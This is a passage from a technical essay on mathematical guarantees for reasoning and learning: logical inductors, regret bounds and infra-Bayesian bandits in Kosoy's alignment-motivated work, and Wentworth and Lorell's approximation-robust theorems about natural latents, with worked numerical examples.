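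This argument rules out infinitely many swings, but it doesn't give a date for the last one. Because it uses a different trader for each sentence and each pair of prices, it also doesn't give a single date after which the swings have stopped for all of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every sentence whose negation is a theorem at $0. Two logical inductors with the same axioms therefore agree in the limit about every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove, but they may disagree about the rest.

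The criterion also constrains how prices approach their limits. A market that used the limiting prices from the first day would fail it. Take an infinite list of yes-or-no questions for which the axioms allow every combination of answers. The limiting prices of "yes" and "no" to the first question sum to $1, so the cheaper answer costs at most 50 cents. Adding whichever answer to the second question makes the pair cheaper gives a pair that costs at most 25 cents. On day n, a trader buys one share in the string of n answers built up in this way, and its total spending never exceeds $1. But in the world where all these answers are correct, which always remains plausible, every share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth grows without limit. As with the convergence proof, a full proof has to smooth over near-ties. A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices respond to the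 trader's purchases.

### Learning theorems before their proofs

A reasoner can easily get theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when a proof search finds its proof. But such a reasoner would never raise a theorem's probability before finding the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors do better. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the statement for that n, but the search might not find this proof until day f(n), where f grows as fast as we like. For all large enough n, the market still gives the nth statement a high price by day n. Garrabrant and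 colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The proof again uses a trader. It waits for a day a on which φₐ costs less than 1 − ε dollars, buys a share, holds it until the search finds a proof of φₐ, and repeats. It gains at least ε dollars each round and never has more than $1 at risk. If φₐ were priced this low on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market.

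Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner", but their theorem gives no bound on N, the day after which the error stays below a given ε. The learning is timely only relative to the proof search. After day N, the market is f(n) − n days ahead of the search on the nth sentence, but before day N it may be wrong about every sentence in the sequence. The theorem also allows faster learning, since the even-numbered sentences form an efficient sequence of their own. The market therefore eventually learns φ₂ₙ by day n, and by a similar argument it eventually learns the n²th sentence by day n, but each speed-up has its own N, which may be later.

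### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it considers 80% likely are true. The theorem for logical inductors covers an efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the axioms settle. Take the sentences φₙ whose price on day n falls in a chosen band, such as 70 to 80 cents, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the fraction of them that are true converges, its limit is between 70% and 80%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the band infinitely often. Intuitively, if 90% of the sentences in the band were true in the long run, a trader could profit by buying every one of them at 80 cents or less. The theorem gives less weight to sentences near the edges of the band, to keep the trader's orders continuous.

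The theorem requires the band to recur forever, and its main conclusion also requires the fraction of true sentences to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence where it doesn't converge, with sentences grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of π is even and false if it is odd, and the digits are too far along for anyone to predict. A good reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the tenth cluster has a billion sentences, nine times as many as the first nine clusters together, so when it ends, the fraction of true sentences so far is either at least 90% or at most 10%. The eleventh cluster may reverse this, and the fraction keeps swinging forever. Someone who inspected the record after the tenth cluster would conclude that the reasoner was badly calibrated, although no better forecast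 was available.

A forecaster can also easily fake calibration. If its 80% predictions come true too rarely, it can raise the fraction that come true by assigning 80% to some statements it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also seek a stronger property, that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the prices. They obtain it when the frequency of truth converges, or when the market gets good feedback about earlier sentences.

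### No computable deadline

The argument about logical inductors in the first section used one function that supplied a deadline for every theorem at every level of precision. No program can supply even a single crude deadline per sentence. The argument requires only that the prices be computable and tend to 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, so it applies to every method of assigning probabilities that meets these conditions, not just to logical inductors.

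1. Suppose that a program computes, for each sentence φ, a day N(φ) from which the price of φ stays within 1/3 of its limit.
2. Given any sentence φ, compute N(φ) and the price of φ on that day. Then round the price, answering "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.
3. If φ is a theorem, its limit is 1, so the price is above 2/3 and the answer is "yes". If φ is refutable, its limit is 0, so the price is below 1/3 and the answer is "no".
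4. This gives a program, R, that always halts and separates the theorems from the refutable sentences. Its answers about other sentences don't matter.
5. R can't exist. Write a program Q that runs R on the sentence "Q outputs 0" and does the opposite, so that Q outputs 1 if R answers "yes" and 0 if R answers "no". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If R answers "yes", then Q outputs 1. A finite calculation proves this, so the sentence is refutable and R should have answered "no". If R answers "no", then Q outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and R should have answered "yes".

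The barrier also affects the result about learning theorems in time. Suppose a program could turn the code for any sequence into a deadline that was valid whenever the sequence consisted only of theorems or only of refutable sentences. The sequence that repeats one sentence φ forever is efficient to write down, so we could give its code to the program, round the price of φ at the deadline, and again obtain R.

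Deadlines are still possible for restricted classes of sentences. For example, if a sentence concerns a calculation with a known running time, we can settle it by running the calculation. But there is no general way to compute whether a price that has stayed at 97 cents for a million days is close to its final value.

### How much a limit is worth

Critics of logical induction object that all of its guarantees are asymptotic, and that convergence in the limit doesn't show whether a method is any good. For example, Newton's method solves an equation numerically by using the slope of a curve to improve its guess, and it usually gets close in a few steps. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order and keeping the best one so far also converges to the answer, but only Newton's method is useful. The critics think that the list of traders resembles the list of fractions. Trader k doesn't join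 until day k, so ending the list at trader 10¹⁰⁰ would invalidate the theorems without changing any price before day 10¹⁰⁰. They argue that the property the theorems rely on therefore can't be what makes the algorithm behave well or badly within a human lifetime.

Defenders reply that logical induction is an existence proof, and that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic too. Logical induction shows that a single computable process can have a long list of properties people had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, which wasn't obvious in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an earlier proposal by Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. Defenders also point to statistical learning theory, which shows that if a class of prediction rules is limited enough, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its data will approach the best rule in the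 class. They argue that this theorem was worth having even though finding the rule with the fewest errors is intractable in general for a neural network, and engineers use a different procedure.

Critics reply that a limit theorem is reassuring only where good finite results usually accompany it. A polynomial-time algorithm is encouraging because, for most natural problems, people go on to find a fast one. If a problem were proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, few would take an exponential-time one as a sign that the problem was solved in practice. The case for logical induction is weaker still, because no computable function bounds its convergence time.

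I don't think the comparison with statistical learning theory resolves this, because the theorem about prediction rules gives explicit sample sizes, and logical induction has no counterpart that covers every sentence. But the barrier comes from the task rather than the algorithm, so it isn't a fair criticism of logical inductors in particular. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Their theorems establish that the properties are compatible, but give little reason to expect good prices on any given day.

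### A limit on each trader's winnings

The algorithm also bounds its traders' wealth at every finite time. The traders start with at most $1 between them, and the market loses less than $1 to them by any given day, so their combined wealth is always below $2 in every plausible world. The budget cap keeps each trader's wealth from going negative, so each trader also has less than $2. A trader with starting wealth w can therefore multiply it by less than 2/w.

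Consider trader 20, which starts with 2⁻²⁰ dollars, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. It can multiply this by less than 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. Suppose it stakes everything it has on a theorem whenever the price is 50 cents or less. Each success at least doubles its wealth, so it can succeed at most 20 times. The same reasoning limits smaller errors:

| What the trader bets on | Gain per success | Most successes possible |
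|---|---|---|
| Theorems priced at 50 cents or less | at least 2 times | 20 |
| Theorems priced at 90 cents or less | at least 1.11 times | 138 |
| Theorems priced at 99 cents or less | at least 1.01 times | 1,448 |
| A price that swings from 40 cents to 60 cents | at least 1.5 times | 35 |

Smoothing the thresholds changes these figures slightly.

The table limits how many mistakes the trader can profit from, but not when they happen. Suppose the trader bets on a single sentence that the search has already proved. Shares in the sentence are worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader can bet again the next day with its increased wealth. The market can then price the sentence at 90 cents or less on at most 138 days after the trader starts betting, but those days could come in the first year or after day 10¹⁰⁰.

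The limit is much weaker for theorems that the search hasn't proved yet, because the trader's money is tied up until the proof arrives. Suppose the search proves the nth theorem in a sequence on day 2ⁿ. The trader buys the 20th theorem on day 20 and doubles its money on day 1,048,576. It then buys that day's theorem, which pays out on day 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 300,000 digits. By then the trader has had only two of its 20 possible successes. Spreading its money over several theorems doesn't help, since it can't borrow against unproven shares. This trader therefore doesn't prevent the market from pricing each day's new theorem at 50 cents for longer than any real reasoner will run.

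### Why no bound covers every trader

After any given date, some trader can still multiply its wealth by more than, say, 10, because its code can contain facts that the market has had no time to work out. A guarantee that ruled this out from some date onward would have been better.

For any late day t, there is a program that computes the market's day-t prices for the million sentences "this program outputs 0" through "this program outputs 999,999", then outputs the number whose sentence is cheapest. The prices are computable, so the program halts and a proof search eventually proves which sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to assign mutually exclusive sentences probabilities that sum to at most 1. For large t, the million prices therefore sum to at most about $1, and the cheapest is at most about a millionth of a dollar. Some trader has the correct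 number written into its code, buys that sentence on day t and multiplies its wealth by about a million. This trader is efficient because it only reads out a stored number.

This is consistent with the limit on winnings. A trader that multiplies its wealth by a million must have started with less than two millionths of a dollar. Each day t has a different lucky trader, with its own limit. Similarly, a Bayesian learner takes longer to reach the truth when it initially gave the truth a lower probability.

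The choice of starting wealth therefore matters a great deal at finite times, though it doesn't affect the limit theorems. A trader whose program is 1,000 bits long might be about number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on the list. Under the rule above, it would join on day 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and could double its wealth about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times. Suppose a program of L bits instead starts with 2⁻ᴸ dollars and joins on day L. If no program is the beginning of another, total starting wealth is still at most $1. The same trader then joins on day 1,000 and can double its wealth at most 1,000 times. Both versions are logical inductors. The second has a far better guarantee for simple patterns, but its algorithm has to handle exponentially many traders within the first thousand days.

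Theorems that limit the number of mistakes but not when they occur are also common in learning theory. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* identifies which classes of hypotheses allow a bound on regret and which force arbitrarily slow learning.

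## Learning theory between the limit and the explicit rate

Learning theory includes both limit theorems and explicit rates. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, has proved both kinds of result for AI alignment. Her 2017 limit theorem covers hypotheses that only partly describe the environment, and in 2024 she proved explicit rates for agents that act on such hypotheses.

### Regret and learnability

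Suppose an agent acts for T rounds in an environment it doesn't know. Let V* be the best average reward per round that someone who knew the environment could expect. The agent's regret is its expected shortfall:

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward over T rounds]

If regret R_T grows more slowly than T, the average regret R_T/T tends to zero, and the agent eventually does about as well per round as one that knew the environment from the start.

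*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if some family of policies has regret that vanishes in the limit in every environment of the class. Some classes are not learnable. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move sends the agent to Heaven forever and going right sends it to Hell forever, and that a second environment swaps the two outcomes. A policy that goes left with probability p loses a fraction 1 − p of the attainable reward in the first environment and p in the second, so it loses at least half in one of them, no matter how long the agent lives.

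Learnability in this sense is asymptotic, because regret may vanish at a different speed in each environment and the definition puts no bound on any of them. A regret rate supplies the bound. The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews an algorithm that scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln T / t), where t is the number of times the agent has played that arm. It always plays the arm with the highest score. If that arm is good, the agent loses nothing, and if it isn't, each play shrinks its bonus until another arm overtakes it. With k arms and rewards between −1 and 1, regret is at most

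8√(kT ln T) + 3k

For k = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is about 94,000, or 0.094 per round. It holds for any 10 arms whose payout distributions stay fixed. No algorithm can guarantee regret below √(kT)/10, which is 316 here. A sharper bound applies if the best arm beats the runner-up by a known margin. It is about 22,000 for a margin of 0.1, but grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

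### What an exact assumption saves

A simpler problem shows how much an exact assumption can help. A learner sees correctly labelled examples and must choose one of N = 2²⁰ (about a million) rules for labelling future examples. The chosen rule should be wrong at most 1% of the time (ε = 0.01), with at most a 5% chance of missing this target (δ = 0.05).

Learning theorists call the problem realizable if one of the rules is exactly right. The learner can then discard every rule that makes a mistake. A rule with an error rate above ε survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). This is below δ once

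m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln 1/δ)

which comes to 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 1,700 examples.

If no rule needs to be right, the problem is agnostic, and the learner tries to come within ε of the best rule available. It picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the data. This works if every rule's observed error rate is within ε/2 of its true one, since the comparison between the chosen rule and the best rule is then off by at most ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, gives each rule a chance of at most 2e^(−mε²/2) of breaking this condition. Adding up over all N rules gives

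m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

or about 351,000 examples.

Both bounds apply at finite times. The realizable bound is an exact theorem, because it requires the best rule's error rate h to be zero. The agnostic bound is approximation-robust up to the sampling error, since the chosen rule's error rate is at most h + 0.01 whatever h is. However, it needs 208 times as many examples. Neither bound is very sensitive to the number of rules N. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* notes that such guarantees generally scale with log N, and doubling N adds only 69 examples to the realizable bound.

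The factor of 208 overstates how many more examples a learner needs when the best rule is nearly perfect. If the best rule is wrong 0.1% of the time, a learner that discards rules after one mistake will discard it within 1,686 examples with probability 81%. But a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the same number of examples will have an error rate of at most 2% with probability above 99%. This is because the best rule makes five mistakes or fewer with probability 99.2%, and the chance that any rule with an error rate above 2% makes that few is about 0.1%.

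The bounds also share the exact assumption that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that future examples come from it too.

### Why neither bound suits an agent

An agent can rarely assume that its class of hypotheses contains the truth, because its environment includes other agents, some as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a repeated game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If both players use strategies that lie outside the class, both assumptions are false.

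Agnostic guarantees are much harder to get for agents than for labelling. One labelled example tests all million rules at once, whereas an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Kosoy and Pathak note that regret in the agnostic version of the bandit problem grows with the square root of the number of policies. For 2²⁰ policies, the square root is 1,024, while the logarithm that applies to labelling is about 14. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the environment, agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

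Kosoy's research programme, which she surveys in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, therefore looks for an assumption weaker than realizability that still permits learning. The theory she developed for this, infra-Bayesianism, represents each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents the simplest version, which uses credal sets (closed convex sets of distributions). The agent judges a policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

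### A limit theorem for incomplete models

An early form of this idea concerns prediction without action. Suppose every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it, and the other bits follow no rule that a forecaster could learn. No precise hypothesis in the forecaster's class is true, but the partial description "every second bit is a copy" is true. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a description as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy it.

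Her theorem shows that for any countable list of these sets, there is one forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. The proof adapts the market from logical induction, giving each set gamblers whose bets make money if the true distribution is in the set and the forecast stays away from it. As before, no gambler can win without limit, so the forecast must approach the set.

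The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it requires the true distribution to lie exactly in one of the listed sets. If the copying fails one time in a thousand, the forecaster need not converge to "every second bit is a copy", although it will converge to "copies at least 99% of the time" if that set is also on the list.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) adds a bound for sequences of bits. Its predictor averages over a class of hypotheses and has access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of randomised programs, including programs that use the device. Suppose a model gives, at each step, an interval that should contain the probability of a 1. We can build a rival forecaster that uses the predictor's forecast when it lies inside the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. The predictor's class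 contains this rival, and Kusum proves that the rival's total advantage in logarithmic score never exceeds the length of a program describing the rival plus a constant.

If the true probability is always in the interval, the rival gains at least 2d² in expectation each time the predictor's forecast misses the interval by d, which limits the total expected squared miss. If the description and constant come to 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is below 3,500 over all time. Like the limit on a trader's winnings, this restricts how many errors occur but not when. No ordinary computer can run the predictor.

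### Explicit rates for sets

Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis extends the idea to choosing actions. Each arm has a credal set, and on each round an adversary may choose any distribution in it, taking the whole history into account. In an example from the thesis, the agent chooses the durations of traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and the split between the two varies unpredictably with the weather, the films and the lights. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant. A hypothesis fixes this total and leaves the split open.

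Regret needs a new benchmark here because no learner can guarantee matching an agent that knows the adversary's choices in advance. Kosoy uses V*, the highest worst-case reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets but not the adversary's choices. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses still consistent with the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results allow it to shrink the set.

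Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, obtain better rates from a more general method. They also use "learnable" in a stronger sense, requiring worst-case regret over the whole class to grow no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. This is a uniform rate, unlike the limit in the definition that admits any speed. The known bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

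| Result | Regret after T rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, linear conditions | Z²·W^(5/6)·(R/S)·√T | no guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy, linear conditions | Z·√W·R·(1 + 1/S)·√T | not efficient |
| Appel and Kosoy, repeated episodes | H·√(n³·A·T) | not efficient |
| Kosoy and Pathak, linear conditions on balls | √T, times a polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the reward range | polynomial |

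In the linear results, Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear conditions a hypothesis puts on the average outcome, and R measures the size of a hypothesis's parameters. The number of arms doesn't matter and can be infinite. S measures how sharply the conditions cut through the space of possible outcomes. Suppose that space is a disc of radius 1 and the condition is a straight line passing 0.99 from the centre. The permitted outcomes then form a chord of half-length 0.14, and S is 0.14. Moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks the chord to a point. A small error in the learner's estimate of the line can therefore cause a much larger error in its estimate of the worst case, and 1/S bounds the magnification.

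For repeated episodes, H is the number of steps in an episode, n the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the regret bound is about 632√T. The bound on average regret per episode falls to 0.1 after roughly 40 million episodes, where an episode is worth at most about 1.

Appel and Kosoy's method predicts outcomes with another market of bettors, one for each hypothesis. For a finite class of N hypotheses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances (each between 0 and 1) from the predictions to any true hypothesis's set total at most ln(2N/δ), however many rounds there are. For the earlier values of N and δ this bound is 17.6, so the expected squared distance can exceed 0.01 on at most 1,755 rounds. But closeness to the set isn't enough for good decisions. If a true hypothesis implies only that an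 arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8, then a forecast of 0.9 is inside the set but always too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates, which limits their total to about 4.1√T with the same δ.

All these results require some hypothesis in the class to be exactly true on every round. For the linear results, this means the average outcome must satisfy the hypothesis's equations exactly. In the traffic example, the split can vary freely, but the expected total can't deviate by even 1%.

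### Sets and error terms

Regret bounds more commonly allow for a wrong model by adding an error term, so that regret is at most C√T + hT, where h measures the distance from the true environment to the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires the model to be close to the truth everywhere, while real approximations tend to fail outside some region. A set of distributions can express uncertainty only where the model is unreliable. For example, a single distribution that sends half the drivers to the beach is badly wrong on a sunny day, which would increase the error term. The set of all splits includes the sunny-day split, but its benchmark assumes the worst split.

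An error term and a set of distributions can guarantee the same reward. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 in a model, and the true average may differ by up to 0.05. With an error term, the agent's average reward falls short of 0.8 by at most 0.05 in the long run. With a set, it approaches a worst case of 0.75. If the true average instead differs by 0.06, the error term guarantees 0.74, while the theorem about sets guarantees nothing because the true distribution is outside the set.

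Adding wider sets to the class could cover larger errors. Appel and Kosoy show that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, minus that regret. A series of sets with increasing margins would therefore act like an error term. This adds little difficulty with finitely many arms, since standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already compete with the best arm under arbitrary rewards. It is harder with infinitely many arms, because a margin turns an equation into an inequality. Kosoy excludes inequalities because simple examples with them often have poor regret bounds.

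The proofs nevertheless contain steps that tolerate error. Kosoy and Pathak's simplest algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm, picks the arm with the best worst case under that estimate, and widens the estimate if a block's average falls outside it. The average has a sampling error of about 1/√n. A lemma shows that if an outcome violates the true conditions by d, the reward is at most a constant times d below the arm's guaranteed value. Only about log n blocks widen the estimate, and each adds at most about n to the regret. The other blocks add about √n each, so regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, or T^(2/3) with the best choice of n.

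The lemma applies to any violation, whether or not it comes from sampling. Suppose the true average outcome is always within h of what some hypothesis permits. The block averages are then off by about 1/√n + h, and the same steps give an extra regret of about hT, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimensions. Kosoy and Pathak don't state this result, but it follows from their argument and makes the guarantee approximation-robust. They obtain √T regret by ending a block as soon as its outcomes look wrong, an improvement they credit to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

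### Why Kosoy starts with limits

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first". She first looks for precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then for algorithms that provably meet them. The more common order is to take a likely algorithm and ask how to make it safe. In a reply, she claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments, weighted by prior probability. She thinks deep reinforcement learning meets this condition too, but that the right prior and the convergence rate have yet to be described. On this view, vanishing regret in the limit is a minimum requirement, and the rate is a later refinement. This resembles the defence of logical induction as an existence proof.

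A good argument for this order is that a class with no limit theorem has no rate either, so the Heaven and Hell example rules out every rate. But Kosoy's claim depends heavily on what "natural" means, because any algorithm has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that contains only environments where it is optimal. Even with a good prior, average regret can be low while the algorithm fails in some environments. If an environment has prior probability 2⁻²⁰ and regret runs from 0 to 1, average regret must fall below about one in a million before it guarantees anything about that environment.

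Kosoy and Pathak also point out that an algorithm can be impractical even if its average regret tends to zero. Suppose a learner needs 2ᵏ steps of computation to use k observations, and its average regret is then 1/√k. If it waits until round 2ᵏ to use the first k observations, its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds and its average regret still tends to zero, but it reaches an average regret of 0.1 only after 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. Kosoy and Pathak therefore define an efficient learner as one whose regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α > 0.

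Under this definition, their problem becomes intractable, assuming P ≠ NP, with small changes such as making the space of outcomes a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or letting the arms form a general polytope. In one of their examples, learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis.

The move from the 2017 theorem to polynomial-time learners in 2026 gives Kosoy's order some support, although the results with rates cover much less. The 2017 theorem allows any countable list of sets and covers predictions about the distant future. The bandit results cover repeated decisions with no lasting consequences, and Appel and Kosoy's episodes start afresh, so no mistake is permanent.

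## Theorems that carry their errors: natural latents

The regret bounds in the previous section hold after finitely many rounds, but they need some hypothesis to be exactly true. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents still apply when their main conditions fail by a measured amount, and they bound the resulting error in the conclusion. Wentworth's earlier theorems about abstraction did not include such a bound.

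### Abstraction at infinite distance

Wentworth's earlier work treated an abstraction as the information about one part of the world that still matters far away. For example, someone a few feet from a spinning gear can't tell how any single atom in it is vibrating, but can tell how fast the gear turns.

His main result was the Telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → … in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. M₁ might be the state of the gear, and the later variables might be successive layers of air around it. The mutual information between the gear and the nth layer, I(M₁;Mₙ), never increases along the chain and is never negative, so it converges and the loss per step tends to zero. In the limit, conditioning on either of two neighbouring layers gives the same probabilities for M₁.

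In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth told Filan that the Telephone theorem is "just talking about limits as you get far away". The theorem has no unit of distance, because one can pack the layers closely or loosely. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he wrote that the Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half. His other definitions of abstraction were no more tolerant of error. One kept the information that survives resampling parts of a system forever. Another used the smallest variable that makes the parts exactly independent.

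Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's sketch of the Telephone theorem into a full proof and objected to its reliance on a limit. A gear's speed matters to someone nearby, but noise wipes out information about it before it reaches another galaxy. They argue that most interesting abstractions exist only at finite distances, which a theorem about infinite distance does not cover. Finite distances also raise questions such as whether abstraction comes in separate levels or changes smoothly with scale.

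Chan, Lang and Jenner add in *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their critique, that neighbouring layers need not agree exactly at any finite step. For example, suppose people whisper one bit along a line, and the nth person mishears it with probability 4⁻ⁿ. The chance that the current message matches the original is 75% after one whisper, 71.9% after two and 71.2% after three, and it tends to about 71.0%. Some information survives forever, but the probabilities change slightly at every step. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is a small summary, since it applies equally to a chain that preserves everything.

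The proof's one finite result is that a message with 100 bits of entropy can lose 0.1 bits or more on at most 1,000 steps. Like the limit on a trader's winnings, this bounds the number of bad steps but does not determine when they happen.

Wentworth accepted the criticism about limits. When he and Lorell introduced natural latents, they described the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously".

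### Fitting a diagram to within ε bits

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. A distribution P fits a diagram exactly if it is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its parents. It fits to within ε bits if

D( P(Y₁, …, Yₙ) ‖ P(Y₁ | parents of Y₁) × … × P(Yₙ | parents of Yₙ) ) ≤ ε

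To see what this measures, list the variables so that parents come before children. P is always the product of the probabilities of each variable given all the earlier ones. The divergence therefore splits into one term per variable:

error = sum over i of I(Yᵢ ; earlier variables that are not parents | parents of Yᵢ)

Each term is the information that a variable shares with earlier variables beyond what its parents account for.

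If a diagram's only arrows go from a latent variable Λ to X₁ and X₂, its error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ). This is zero exactly when Λ is a mediator, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For the two fair coins from the first section, where Λ is whether they match, the error is 1 bit.

A diagram with arrows from X to Y and from X to a second copy of Y can also express that X determines Y. Its error is the information the two copies share given X, which is H(Y|X).

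### Errors that add

Wentworth and Lorell's Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram out of several old ones. For each variable, we choose one of the old diagrams and copy the variable's incoming arrows from it. If P fits each old diagram approximately, and one ordering of the variables puts parents before children in all of them, then P fits the new diagram to within the sum of the original errors.

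The proof follows from the sum above. The error of the new diagram has one term per variable, and each of these terms also appears in the error of one of the old diagrams. Information is never negative, so adding the unused terms can only increase the total.

The database example from the first section combines two diagrams, with errors of 0.01 and 0.02 bits. One has arrows from A and B to C and represents the independence of A and B. The other is the chain A → B → C and represents the independence of A and C given B. Taking B's incoming arrows from the first diagram, where it has none, and C's from the second gives a diagram in which A is not connected to B → C. Its error is at most 0.03 bits, so A is nearly independent of B and C together.

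The shared order is essential. Any two variables fit both A → B and B → A with zero error. If we could take A's incoming arrows from the first diagram and B's from the second, the combined diagram would have no arrows, which would falsely imply that every pair of variables is independent.

Another rule attaches a copy of Y to any diagram that contains X, with a single arrow from X. The error grows by the information Y shares with the other variables once X is known. This is at most H(Y|X), the entropy left in Y given X.

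### A mediator determines a redund

The main theorem compares two latent variables for the same observations. The first, Λ, is a mediator between X₁ and X₂. The second, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, which means that each observation alone is enough to recover it. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a redund. Their theorem is that any mediator determines any redund. If both conditions hold only approximately, with

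I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε_med, H(Λ′|X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_red

then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Λ contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ′ is part of that shared information, so Λ must contain Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by attaching one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂ in the mediation diagram, which adds 2ε_red to the error. The two copies of Λ′ are then independent given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′.

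The same argument works without diagrams:

1. The uncertainty H(Λ′|Λ) equals I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), which is at most ε_red.
2. Adding X₂ alongside Λ′ can't reduce the information shared with X₁, so I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) is at most I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ).
3. That quantity equals I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).
4. The first of these terms is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′|X₂), which is at most ε_red.

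The bound has the form required in the first section and shrinks in proportion to the errors. It also limits how often the best guess of one variable from another is wrong, since the probability of a wrong guess is at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

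The observations X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias, and the redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is exactly zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch almost determines it, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty according to a short script that sums over the 1,001² combinations of head counts. The median is seriously uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens 6% of the time. The uncertainty can then be up to one bit.

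With ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is at most about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a better bound as an exercise. It counts the two redundancy errors separately, and because only one of them is above zero here, it gives 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large. That bound guarantees that guessing the median from the bias fails at most 6% of the time, while the true rate is about 1.3%.

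The median is a redund but not a mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because the number of heads in one is a good predictor of the number in the other, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of these bits.

### Why more observations can mean a weaker bound

Suppose we treated each flip as a separate observation. This would weaken the guarantee in two ways.

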